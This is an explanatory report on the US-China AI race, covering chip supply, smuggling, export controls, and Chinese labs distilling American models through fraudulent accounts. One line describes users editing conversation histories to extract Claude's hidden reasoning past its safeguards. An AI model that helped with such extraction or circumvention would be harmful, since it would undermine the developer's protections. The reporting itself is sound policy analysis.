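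Memory is another bottleneck. An AI chip spends much of its time fetching numbers, so it needs stacks of very fast *high-bandwidth memory* beside the processor. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Chinese companies are only beginning to produce it in quantity, so Huawei may have more processors than it can turn into finished chips.

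Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Feith says Nvidia's newest chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He adds that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, launched in early 2026, still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

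Huawei could try to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. In 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations tested this idea using assumptions that favour Huawei, with output of 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster and it is selling more of them. Feith cites a lower estimate for 2026, of 1% to 2% of American production.

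Blablová and Rahman (2025) were more impressed. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, they found Chinese hardware catching up on several measures, although they did not expect it to overtake the West's. They quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said China was "very, very close". Huang wants permission to sell in China, and a strong Huawei helps his argument. But Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told People's Daily in June 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind and that the Americans exaggerated its achievements.

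Ren also explained that Huawei compensates by linking many chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them and can do more calculations per second than Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same period, but uses about four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so this is a reasonable trade as long as Huawei can make about five times as many chips per system as Nvidia.

#### Did Zhipu train GLM-5 on Chinese chips?

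Many reports said Zhipu trained GLM-5, released in February 2026, entirely on Huawei chips. If that is true, a Chinese laboratory could get close to the frontier without Nvidia. But saying a model "relied on domestic chips" can also mean that the company runs the finished model on them, which is much easier than training one. DoNews' *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (2026), a Chinese commentary from June, says that Chinese chips are mostly used to run finished models and have only a marginal role in training.

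DePue's evidence also gives some reason for doubt. The newest Zhipu model whose origin he could identify appears to have started training on Nvidia Hopper chips. This doesn't show how Zhipu trained GLM-5, and a company could start training a model on one kind of chip and continue on another.

There are better examples of training on Chinese chips. In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, Shen (2026) describes five models from Chinese developers, including a small image generator from Zhipu, and reports that more laboratories are trying domestic chips for the earlier phases of training. Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia in the parts of the model that Meituan released. LongCat's popularity on OpenRouter is good evidence that Chinese companies can build a useful model without American chips, though no model trained this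 way has yet been the best in China.

### Other ways to get American chips

Chinese companies bought some of their chips legally, including large numbers of H800s, which met the first American limits of October 2022 until Washington banned them a year later. The next legal chip was the H20. The Trump administration approved the much stronger H200 in December 2025, but none had reached China by April 2026, according to Feith.

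Smuggling is much harder to measure. The estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents has a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through Malaysia.

Chinese companies also used American chips without bringing them into China. Feith describes an apparent gap in the rules from May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule without replacing it. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could then buy Blackwell servers, until the Commerce Department said on 31 May 2026 that they needed a licence. Chinese companies could also rent chips in somebody else's data centre.

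DePue has found evidence that several laboratories used such chips. Before training starts, a computer fills the model with random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Their order depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of the original numbers survive training, so DePue can search for the seed and the type of chip that would reproduce them.

He identified Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026. These include DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose makers had said what hardware they used, and the matches are far too close to be chance. But the method identifies only the chip that created a model's starting numbers. The same type of chip very likely did the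 training, but the method cannot show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law.

On 19 November 2026, the United States began requiring Chinese companies to get a licence to use large clusters in overseas data centres, with a threshold equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). DePue's best estimates for the Blackwell training runs he examined are all above that threshold. Moonshot had recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia.

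The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the company's plans. The estimate is useful because it puts a figure on how much those chips matter to one lab, but it is a forecast from anonymous insiders and assumes a complete cut-off.

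#### Getting more from each chip

Chinese labs have also learned to work with fewer chips. They keep the number of active parameters low and store numbers with fewer digits so that a chip can process more of them at once. American labs do this too, but Chan says it is more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity".

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese research shifted towards compression, cheaper ways of running models and similar topics after the controls of October 2022. The timing fits Chan's explanation, but ChatGPT came out less than two months after the controls and changed what AI researchers everywhere worked on. Jin and colleagues claim only an association between the controls and the shift.

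Efficiency helps a follower less than it might seem to. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American labs can apply them to many more chips. A better method lets a Chinese lab reach a given level of capability sooner, but it closes the gap only if the leaders don't adopt it or already had one as good.

### Learning from American models

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one, which researchers call the teacher. A laboratory might go about it like this:

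1. It writes a large number of questions, such as programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if the teacher reveals it.
3. It throws out answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run.
4. It trains its own model to produce the remaining answers.

A lab can also use the teacher to grade its own model's answers and reward the model for high scores. Both methods spare the lab from discovering good answers by trial and error.

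In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training by trial and error on reasoning problems, the model solved 47% of the problems on a mathematics competition. A copy trained on R1's answers solved 73%. R1 was much stronger than the Qwen model, so this result probably exaggerates how much a laboratory near the frontier could gain from training on another model's answers.

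#### What the Americans allege

Distillation is a normal technique that companies often use to make small versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling other companies' models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The News International. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns, according to Chan.

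In July Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3 and had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips. DePue later traced Kimi K3 to either the GB300 or the closely related GB200, which supports the claim about the chips. This suggests that the American government had good information about Moonshot, but it doesn't confirm the claim about Fable.

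The Chinese companies have said little in reply. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the state-owned Global Times. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation common practice and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". His defence of distillation in general doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

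DeepSeek gave a more specific answer in 2025, in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. It said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The same could well be true of the training data for every recent model. DeepSeek's answer does not cover what it did with Claude afterwards.

#### How much does it help?

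Late in training, a small amount of excellent data can matter more than trillions of ordinary words, so the value of data can't be judged by its volume. If an average exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 200 million exchanges would produce 400 billion tokens, less than 3% of the data DeepSeek used for V3. That many tokens would cost about $10 million at $25 per million, a typical price for output from one of Anthropic's best models in early 2026.

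The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a less direct way to detect distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Claude should be good at programming and bad at hacking, as Kimi K3 is. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking. A Chinese model can also fall far behind in an area Anthropic has no reason to block, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in abstract reasoning.

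Fable 5's answers could have shaped only the last stage of Kimi K3's training. Anthropic released Fable 5 just 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and DePue estimates that the main training run took at least two months. But distillation is most useful in the last stage, and earlier Claude models could have helped before then.

Measuring the effect of distillation properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the American models' answers, and no company has published such a test for a frontier model. The best available figure comes from DeepSeek's researchers, who, according to The News International, estimated in October that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they lost access to distillation completely. By that estimate, distillation shortens the lag of one of China's best laboratories by three to six months. The estimate is second-hand,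 but DeepSeek's researchers know what went into their models and had no obvious reason to overstate their dependence on American ones.

#### Measures against distillation

American companies tightened their defences in the autumn. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation histories, which some had apparently done to extract Claude's reasoning. It also separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones. Zhou adds that by mid-October the US government had not blacklisted any company over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it.

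The defences seem to be having some effect. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times reports that better safeguards against distillation helped delay the release, and that the new limits on overseas compute could push it into 2027. Zhipu released the smaller GLM-5.4 instead and says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times its size.

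The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the combined pressure as a sudden threat to methods Chinese developers have long relied on. "Dire" may be too strong. The nine-month lag DeepSeek estimates would put it roughly where CAISI placed it in April, and a determined company may get around the defences against distillation by opening new accounts or buying saved conversations from others. But DeepSeek's estimate covers only the loss of distillation, and a laboratory that also loses overseas chips could fall further behind.

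### Why following is cheaper than leading

Suppose one research idea in twenty works, and each takes the same amount of compute to test. On average, the leader has to run twenty tests to find a good idea. A follower that learns which idea worked needs only one test, plus a few more to get the details right, so it could keep up for quite a while with a seventh of the leader's compute.

Often the follower only needs to know that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that its o1 model solved harder problems when it reasoned for longer before answering, but kept most of the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did much the same. DeepSeek's researchers had to work out much of the method themselves, but they knew the approach worked. Followers also read published papers, hire people from other labs and buy better chips than the leader had when it did the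 same work.

These advantages shrink as the follower catches up. A lab that copies every successful idea can get very close to the leader but cannot pass it without new ideas of its own. Chinese labs do have new ideas, and American labs copy them. But Wang notes that American labs earn far more money and attract many of China's best researchers, partly by offering more compute.

#### Will automated research widen the gap?

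Automating AI research could make chips more important. In the formula Cotra uses, the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). If DeepSeek had as many researchers as OpenAI but one thirty-sixth of the compute, it would make discoveries at one-sixth of OpenAI's pace. If AI models did all the research, labour would depend on chips too. DeepSeek would then have one thirty-sixth of both, and its pace would fall to one thirty-sixth of OpenAI's.

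The real difference would be smaller, since no laboratory has automated all its research, and OpenAI uses many of its chips to serve customers. DeepSeek's lag of only months also shows how much a laboratory can achieve by following others, even if it makes discoveries more slowly. Still, it is fairly clear that the more research AI does, the less China can make up for a shortage of chips with its many talented people.

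Figures from American laboratories reported by 虎嗅网 suggest the process has begun. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's model-development tasks that Claude led under human supervision rose from under 1% to 26%. Between May and October, the work AI agents did each day for the average OpenAI researcher rose from the equivalent of half a working day to 5.7 working days. Yet the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was only 1.68 times its 2025 level. The periods differ, and agents do many things besides experiments, but we would expect this pattern if chips rather than labour limited the number of experiments.

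Chinese laboratories can automate research too, with their own models or with American ones, but each month of delay puts them further behind as research speeds up. They would also suffer if American companies kept their best models private for longer, as Anthropic has done since November, because Chinese laboratories could not distil models without access to them and would find out later which ideas had worked.

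## The case for chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies and armed forces. Some supporters favor the restrictions because they think that superintelligence is close and that it matters who builds it first. Others would want much the same rules even if they were sure nobody would ever build superintelligence.

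### Four years of changing rules

The Biden administration issued the first broad controls in October 2022. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said staying a couple of generations ahead of China in chips was no longer enough, and the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. Part of the reasoning came from *scaling laws*, the observation that models improve at predictable rates as developers add compute and data. If this continues, a country with few advanced chips will struggle to build the best models. Chips are also easier to control than ideas, because only a few companies can make them. In public, though, the Commerce Department talked mostly about China's armed forces, weapons programmes and surveillance.

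The first rules covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed down the connections and sold the result in China as the H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap with a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of calculations per second × bits in each number

An H100 does about 990 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Under the new rules, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. From November 2023, the requirement also covered deliveries in other countries to companies headquartered in China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

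In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to anywhere in the world. The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That threshold is about 30 times the number of calculations DeepSeek used to train V3. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

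#### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 2023 limit. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to review them case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists many of the conditions:

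- American customers must still have enough chips, and the total computing power going to China may not exceed half of what goes to American customers.
- A laboratory in the United States must test the chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so they enter the country on the way to China and incur a 25% tariff.
- The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users.
- The buyer must explain how it keeps such users from renting the chips remotely.

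Deliveries were slow. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. According to the same article, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, but said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping. At $25,000 or more per chip, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales or one of the figures is wrong.

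If the 600,000 chips reached the mainland, they would add about 30% to the estimated 2 million H100 equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. The Chinese government was keeping out a large amount of compute that the US government had been willing to sell. Feith thinks some officials in Beijing may want to force laboratories to rely on Huawei, while others may be holding out for Blackwell chips or already getting better chips by other routes.

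#### The position in December 2026

Under the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between buildings. Most buyers of advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence because of the risk that someone will pass the chips on. Customers headquartered in the United States are exempt.

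According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the Commerce Department's rule aims to hinder the use of "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors to train advanced SI models". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's name for ordinary AI, so the wording isn't evidence that the government wrote the rule with ASI in mind.

The policy has depended heavily on diplomacy. The Trump administration blocked exports of the weaker H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. According to Feith, it also shelved a rule that would have covered the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that in November 2026 Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected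 of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

Many in Congress want rules that are harder for a president to bargain away. The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on the most capable chips into law and make the Commerce Department notify Congress before it approves sensitive sales. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to build in ways to detect smuggling. The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment as tightly as the United States does. Negotiators included all three in the annual defence bill text they released on 8 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on it. The House has separately passed a bill on remote access.

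Washington has also applied export controls to AI models. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used them on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. This order cut off access to existing models, whereas chip controls limit what a rival can build.

### The argument from superintelligence

People who defend the controls because of ASI rely on five premises, though few of them spell out all five:

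1. ASI may arrive soon.
2. Compute largely decides who builds it first.
3. Export controls substantially reduce China's compute.
4. A lead of months matters.
5. It is safer, or better, for the United States to lead than for China to.

#### Timing

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal gives a longer timeline of three to five years if scaling laws continue to hold, which many leaders of the top laboratories expect.

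The main objection is that progress could slow down, and METR's results from 2026 don't establish when ASI will arrive. The case for chip controls depends heavily on that date, because they exploit a manufacturing advantage that China is spending heavily to remove. China will almost certainly still be short of advanced chips if someone builds ASI in two years, but if it takes twenty, today's controls may have little effect on who gets there first.

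#### Compute

Feith expects compute to be the decisive factor, because China has excellent engineers and plenty of electricity but far fewer advanced chips than the United States.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who strongly believes in the race, doubted that limited access to chips would hold China back for long. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he argued that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress. He expected American laboratories' algorithms to give them the same advantage as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but thought Chinese spies could easily steal them. He also expected electricity and construction to limit the largest clusters, and China had added about as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total.

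Aschenbrenner seems to have overestimated China's ability to make chips. He saw a reasonable chance that it could make adequate ones in large numbers within a few years, but two years later Huawei's output was still only a percent or two of American production, by Feith's figures. His point about theft has held up better, but someone who steals an algorithm still needs chips to use it, so secrecy and chip controls work best together.

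#### The effect of the controls

Feith argues that the controls work, since Chinese executives complain about shortages, the Chinese government complains about the rules, and smugglers go to great lengths to evade them. The controls on chipmaking machines may matter most in the long run, because a shipment of chips gives China compute today, while the machines would let it make its own chips for years.

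Smuggling complicates Feith's argument, however, because it shows both that Chinese companies badly want the chips and that they can get around the controls. They have also done so by buying through foreign subsidiaries and renting data centres, and Feith adds that allied suppliers kept selling chipmaking equipment to China. The controls had clearly reduced China's compute by 2026, but by less than would be expected from the written rules. The remote-access rule should make renting data centres harder if the government enforces it.

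The main long-term objection to the controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. This shows that China seeks self-reliance anyway, but the controls may still affect how fast it gets there.

#### A lead of months

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have a similar effect, and that in a fast intelligence explosion even a lead of months could be decisive. Amodei argues more cautiously that a temporary lead might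 become a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

For the comparison to hold, superintelligence would have to speed up military progress tenfold to turn a lead of two and a half years into one of 25 years, and a hundredfold if the lead were three months. The coalition had also built its weapons and trained with them for years, while a country with brilliant designs would still have to manufacture and test the weapons.

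Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to speed up manufacturing and thinks cyberattacks might not need factories. He also expects the leading country to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, but Fearon's arguments about submarines, decoys and smuggled bombs make that hard to accept. A lead of months could still matter in a smaller war or a cyber conflict.

#### American leadership

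Aschenbrenner wants democracies to lead for two reasons. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could watch every citizen and command a robot army that never disobeys, which would remove the usual ways dictatorships end. He also thinks a longer lead would make accidents less likely, because a country that is two years ahead, rather than two months, can spend six months making its AI safe without losing its lead. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this second reason.

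However, a lead over China may not let American laboratories slow down much, since their closest competitors are other American laboratories. If Anthropic is a year ahead of DeepSeek but a month ahead of OpenAI, it can spend only a month on extra precautions before OpenAI catches up, unless OpenAI agrees to do the same. The safety argument for chip controls is therefore much stronger if the government also gets American companies to use some of their lead for safety, through regulation or agreement.

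The political argument has a weakness too. Superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, including an American president or company. American courts and elections are a good reason to prefer American leadership, but nobody knows how well they could restrain anyone with that much power.

#### How certain the premises need to be

An argument that depends on five premises can be much less likely to hold than any one of them. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A one-in-three chance of affecting who controls superintelligence could still justify export controls. Supporters therefore don't have to be certain of any of the premises, but they do have to show that the downsides of the controls aren't too great.

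### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan has since set out a way to choose policies without settling these questions first. He and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government, published the essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which makes eight possible worlds.

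| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Advice on export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten as far as the government can enforce |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | None by name, but protect compute, weights and talent |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Depends on why copying is easy |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | None |
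| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Useful, if they don't hinder American sales elsewhere |
| Six | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | None |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Less useful, and possibly harmful in extreme cases |
| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | None |

The case for tight controls is clearest in World One, where Sullivan and Feldman would extend them to every stage of chip production and would consider a new Manhattan Project. In World Five, they would keep the controls to slow China but put more effort into getting American AI widely used at home and abroad.

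If copying is easy in World Three because China makes good chips of its own, chip controls would be essentially useless. If it is easy because of distillation or theft, the controls could still delay China. The case for controls is weaker in World Seven, where the main contest is to spread AI systems around the world, because restrictions could hinder American companies.

Sullivan and Feldman say little about export controls in the worlds where China isn't racing. But they expect that in World Two, China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. An AI chip stays useful for several years, so China could still use chips it bought before it started racing. Tight controls could therefore make sense in World Two even if China had no current plan to build ASI.

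Policy affects which of these worlds the United States is in. Sullivan and Feldman point out that export controls can make copying harder. Tighter controls might move the United States from World Three to World One, where a lead is worth more. Whether Beijing chose to race would also depend partly on how hard it thought catching up would be.

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to decide which scenario is most likely, then check how badly each policy would turn out if they were wrong. They also prefer policies that can be reversed. That preference favours caution about selling chips, because Washington can lift a ban next year but cannot take back H200s that Nvidia has already sold. But a ban may also have permanent effects, because a Chinese company that has rebuilt its software around Huawei's chips may never return to Nvidia.

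Sullivan helped design the controls, so he has a stake in defending them. That makes his acceptance that they would do little good in some of these worlds more persuasive than the same view from a critic.

### Reasons that don't depend on superintelligence

Feith's testimony makes a long case for export controls without relying on ASI. His reasons are mainly about war, hacking, surveillance and business.

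AI can already help armies find targets and guide weapons. Feith mentions Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian commanders and nuclear officials on the first night of the 12-day war in 2025, and the drones Ukraine launched from deep inside Russia against Russian bombers. He also cites a Reuters report that Super Micro's buyers included two Chinese universities close to the People's Liberation Army. But an army needs far fewer chips than a frontier laboratory does. Controls that leave China with 2 million H100 equivalents cannot stop its armed forces from getting several thousand, but they can still slow the Chinese companies whose most capable models those forces might one day use.

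In hacking, a lead of a few months can matter even without superintelligence. When a new American model can find serious flaws in widely used software, its developer can warn the affected companies before anyone else has a model that good. If Chinese models reach the same level six months later, defenders will have had six months to fix the flaws. The gap in hacking ability between American and Chinese models was unusually large when Kimi K3 came out. Chip controls help preserve such a gap by slowing the training of new Chinese models. They do much less once a capable model exists, because a small group of hackers can run it on very few chips.

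Feith also worries that the Chinese government will use AI to follow individuals through their voices, movements, purchases and medical records, and will sell similar systems to other governments. Surveillance was one of the official reasons for the 2022 controls. But even very broad surveillance may need little compute. Running a model takes about two calculations per active parameter for each token. Suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters reads 5,000 tokens a day about each of China's 1.4 billion people. It would need about 4.5 × 10²³ calculations a day, which 15,000 H100s could do. That is less than 1% of China's estimated compute. Analysing video would take more, but controls on China's total chip supply are unlikely to prevent this kind of surveillance. Sanctions on the companies that build these systems might hinder it more.

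The commercial argument for export controls is that they protect American cloud and AI companies from Chinese competitors. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells in China, but Chinese companies use those chips to compete with other American companies. Feith argues that selling more chips could help China train better models and sell complete AI systems to other countries. This is plausible because more chips would let Chinese companies serve more customers and do more research. But Feith doesn't estimate how much American companies would lose, so his testimony doesn't show whether the loss would exceed Nvidia's income from China.

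The H200 conditions' bans on military buyers and checks on remote users address the fear that the Chinese armed forces will use American chips. They don't address the commercial argument or the argument from superintelligence, because an approved civilian buyer such as Alibaba also competes with American laboratories and has said it wants to build ASI.

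## The arguments against export controls

People oppose chip export controls for different reasons. Some think superintelligence is too far away to justify the controls, others think it is so dangerous that nobody should compete to build it, and Nvidia wants to sell more chips. The six main arguments against the controls start from different beliefs about superintelligence, China and Chinese laboratories, and some of the arguments contradict each other.

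### Superintelligence is not near

Mark MacCarthy argues in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) that, without a clear path to ASI, export controls mainly shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place. He wrote it in February, two months after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. MacCarthy accepts that a blockade might have made sense if ASI were imminent and only the best American chips could produce it, because delaying China by a few years might then have been decisive, but he saw no clear path to ASI.

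His conclusion depends on a forecast, and several of the observations behind it have aged badly.

| What MacCarthy thought in February 2026 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Scaling seemed to have hit a wall, with no dramatic breakthroughs | METR found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months and that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before |
| The big models were becoming commodities that differed in price and ease of use | By December the best American model was 18 points ahead of the best Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index |
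| Zhipu had built GLM-5, a strong coding model, using only Chinese chips | DePue traced six models from other Chinese companies to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and doubts remain about GLM-5 |
| Zhipu's model was dramatically cheaper than comparable American ones | In December GLM-5.4 cost five times as much per task as GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 15 points higher |
| Washington would go on loosening the controls | In November it restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres |

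The whole argument depends on the first row. MacCarthy may have been right that training ever larger models was bringing smaller gains, since METR does not think faster growth in training compute explains Anthropic's acceleration. But progress sped up, largely because AI models began to do more of the research, and that research also needs chips.

The argument would be weak even if ASI were unlikely to arrive soon, because even a modest chance of it could justify the controls. Suppose the controls cost American companies $50 billion a year, Huang's figure for the whole Chinese AI market, and ASI has a 10% chance of arriving while they still matter. The controls would pay for themselves if keeping the lead in that case were worth $500 billion a year, less than 2% of the American economy. If the chance were 0.1%, the lead would have to be worth $50 trillion a year, more than the whole economy.

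The true cost is probably well below $50 billion. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, says in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, that American AI companies can't get enough chips themselves. So Nvidia will usually find another buyer for a chip it can't sell in China. McGuire adds that some of his colleagues were certain that more compute would keep producing better models. He thought this was only a strong possibility, but they all expected the controls to be worthwhile either way.

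Critics have some evidence of larger costs. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls, cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have cost affected American companies $158 billion in market value, compared with $18 billion for the Chinese targets. The American companies' revenue fell 8.9% on average. But these figures cover many kinds of controls over many years, so they are weak evidence about AI chips at a time when demand exceeds supply.

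### China is not racing

If China isn't trying to build ASI, the United States may have no rival to slow down with export controls. Graylin believes the two countries have different goals, and the evidence on the Chinese government's aims mostly supports him. Technology analyst Paul Triolo adds in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the armed forces. On this view, the controls harm ordinary businesses to stop a government plan that doesn't exist.

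Someone who believes that ASI is close can accept this argument only if they also believe that China would not change course in time to matter, or that the controls themselves are the most likely reason it would. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one, though they do not blame the chip controls for this. The American government has repeatedly loosened those controls, which they interpret as a sign that it has not been racing consistently either.

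The main weakness of the argument is that Beijing could change its aims at any time and would still have the chips it had already bought. Some Chinese companies also want to build AGI or ASI whatever their government thinks. And if chip shortages are one reason why China concentrates on factories and robots, its current behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do with plenty of chips. But Beijing has kept out most of the H200s it could have bought, which suggests that shortages aren't the whole explanation.

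People who think China might start racing later could favor renting it computing power over selling it chips. McGuire explains that the United States could cut off a Chinese company's access to an American cloud at once, whereas a ban on chip sales would take a few years to have its full effect. When he recorded the podcast, DeepSeek could legally have trained a model entirely on Microsoft's or Amazon's computers. His host, Sebastian Mallaby, replied that nobody can switch off an account without knowing who is behind it. Renting would therefore require strict checks on customers.

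The 19 November rule closed off much of this option in other countries, but not in the United States. Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

### Chinese laboratories compete anyway

The simplest argument that the controls have failed is that the American lead has shrunk since they began. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the lead at three years or more when the first controls began in October 2022. It shrank to months by early 2025 and seemed to shrink to weeks in July 2026. Graylin says the lead fell from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while Washington was steadily tightening the rules. The smallest of these estimates are doubtful because they depend heavily on which tests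 people use, but Chinese laboratories have certainly stayed close enough to prove wrong anyone who expected the controls to stop them.

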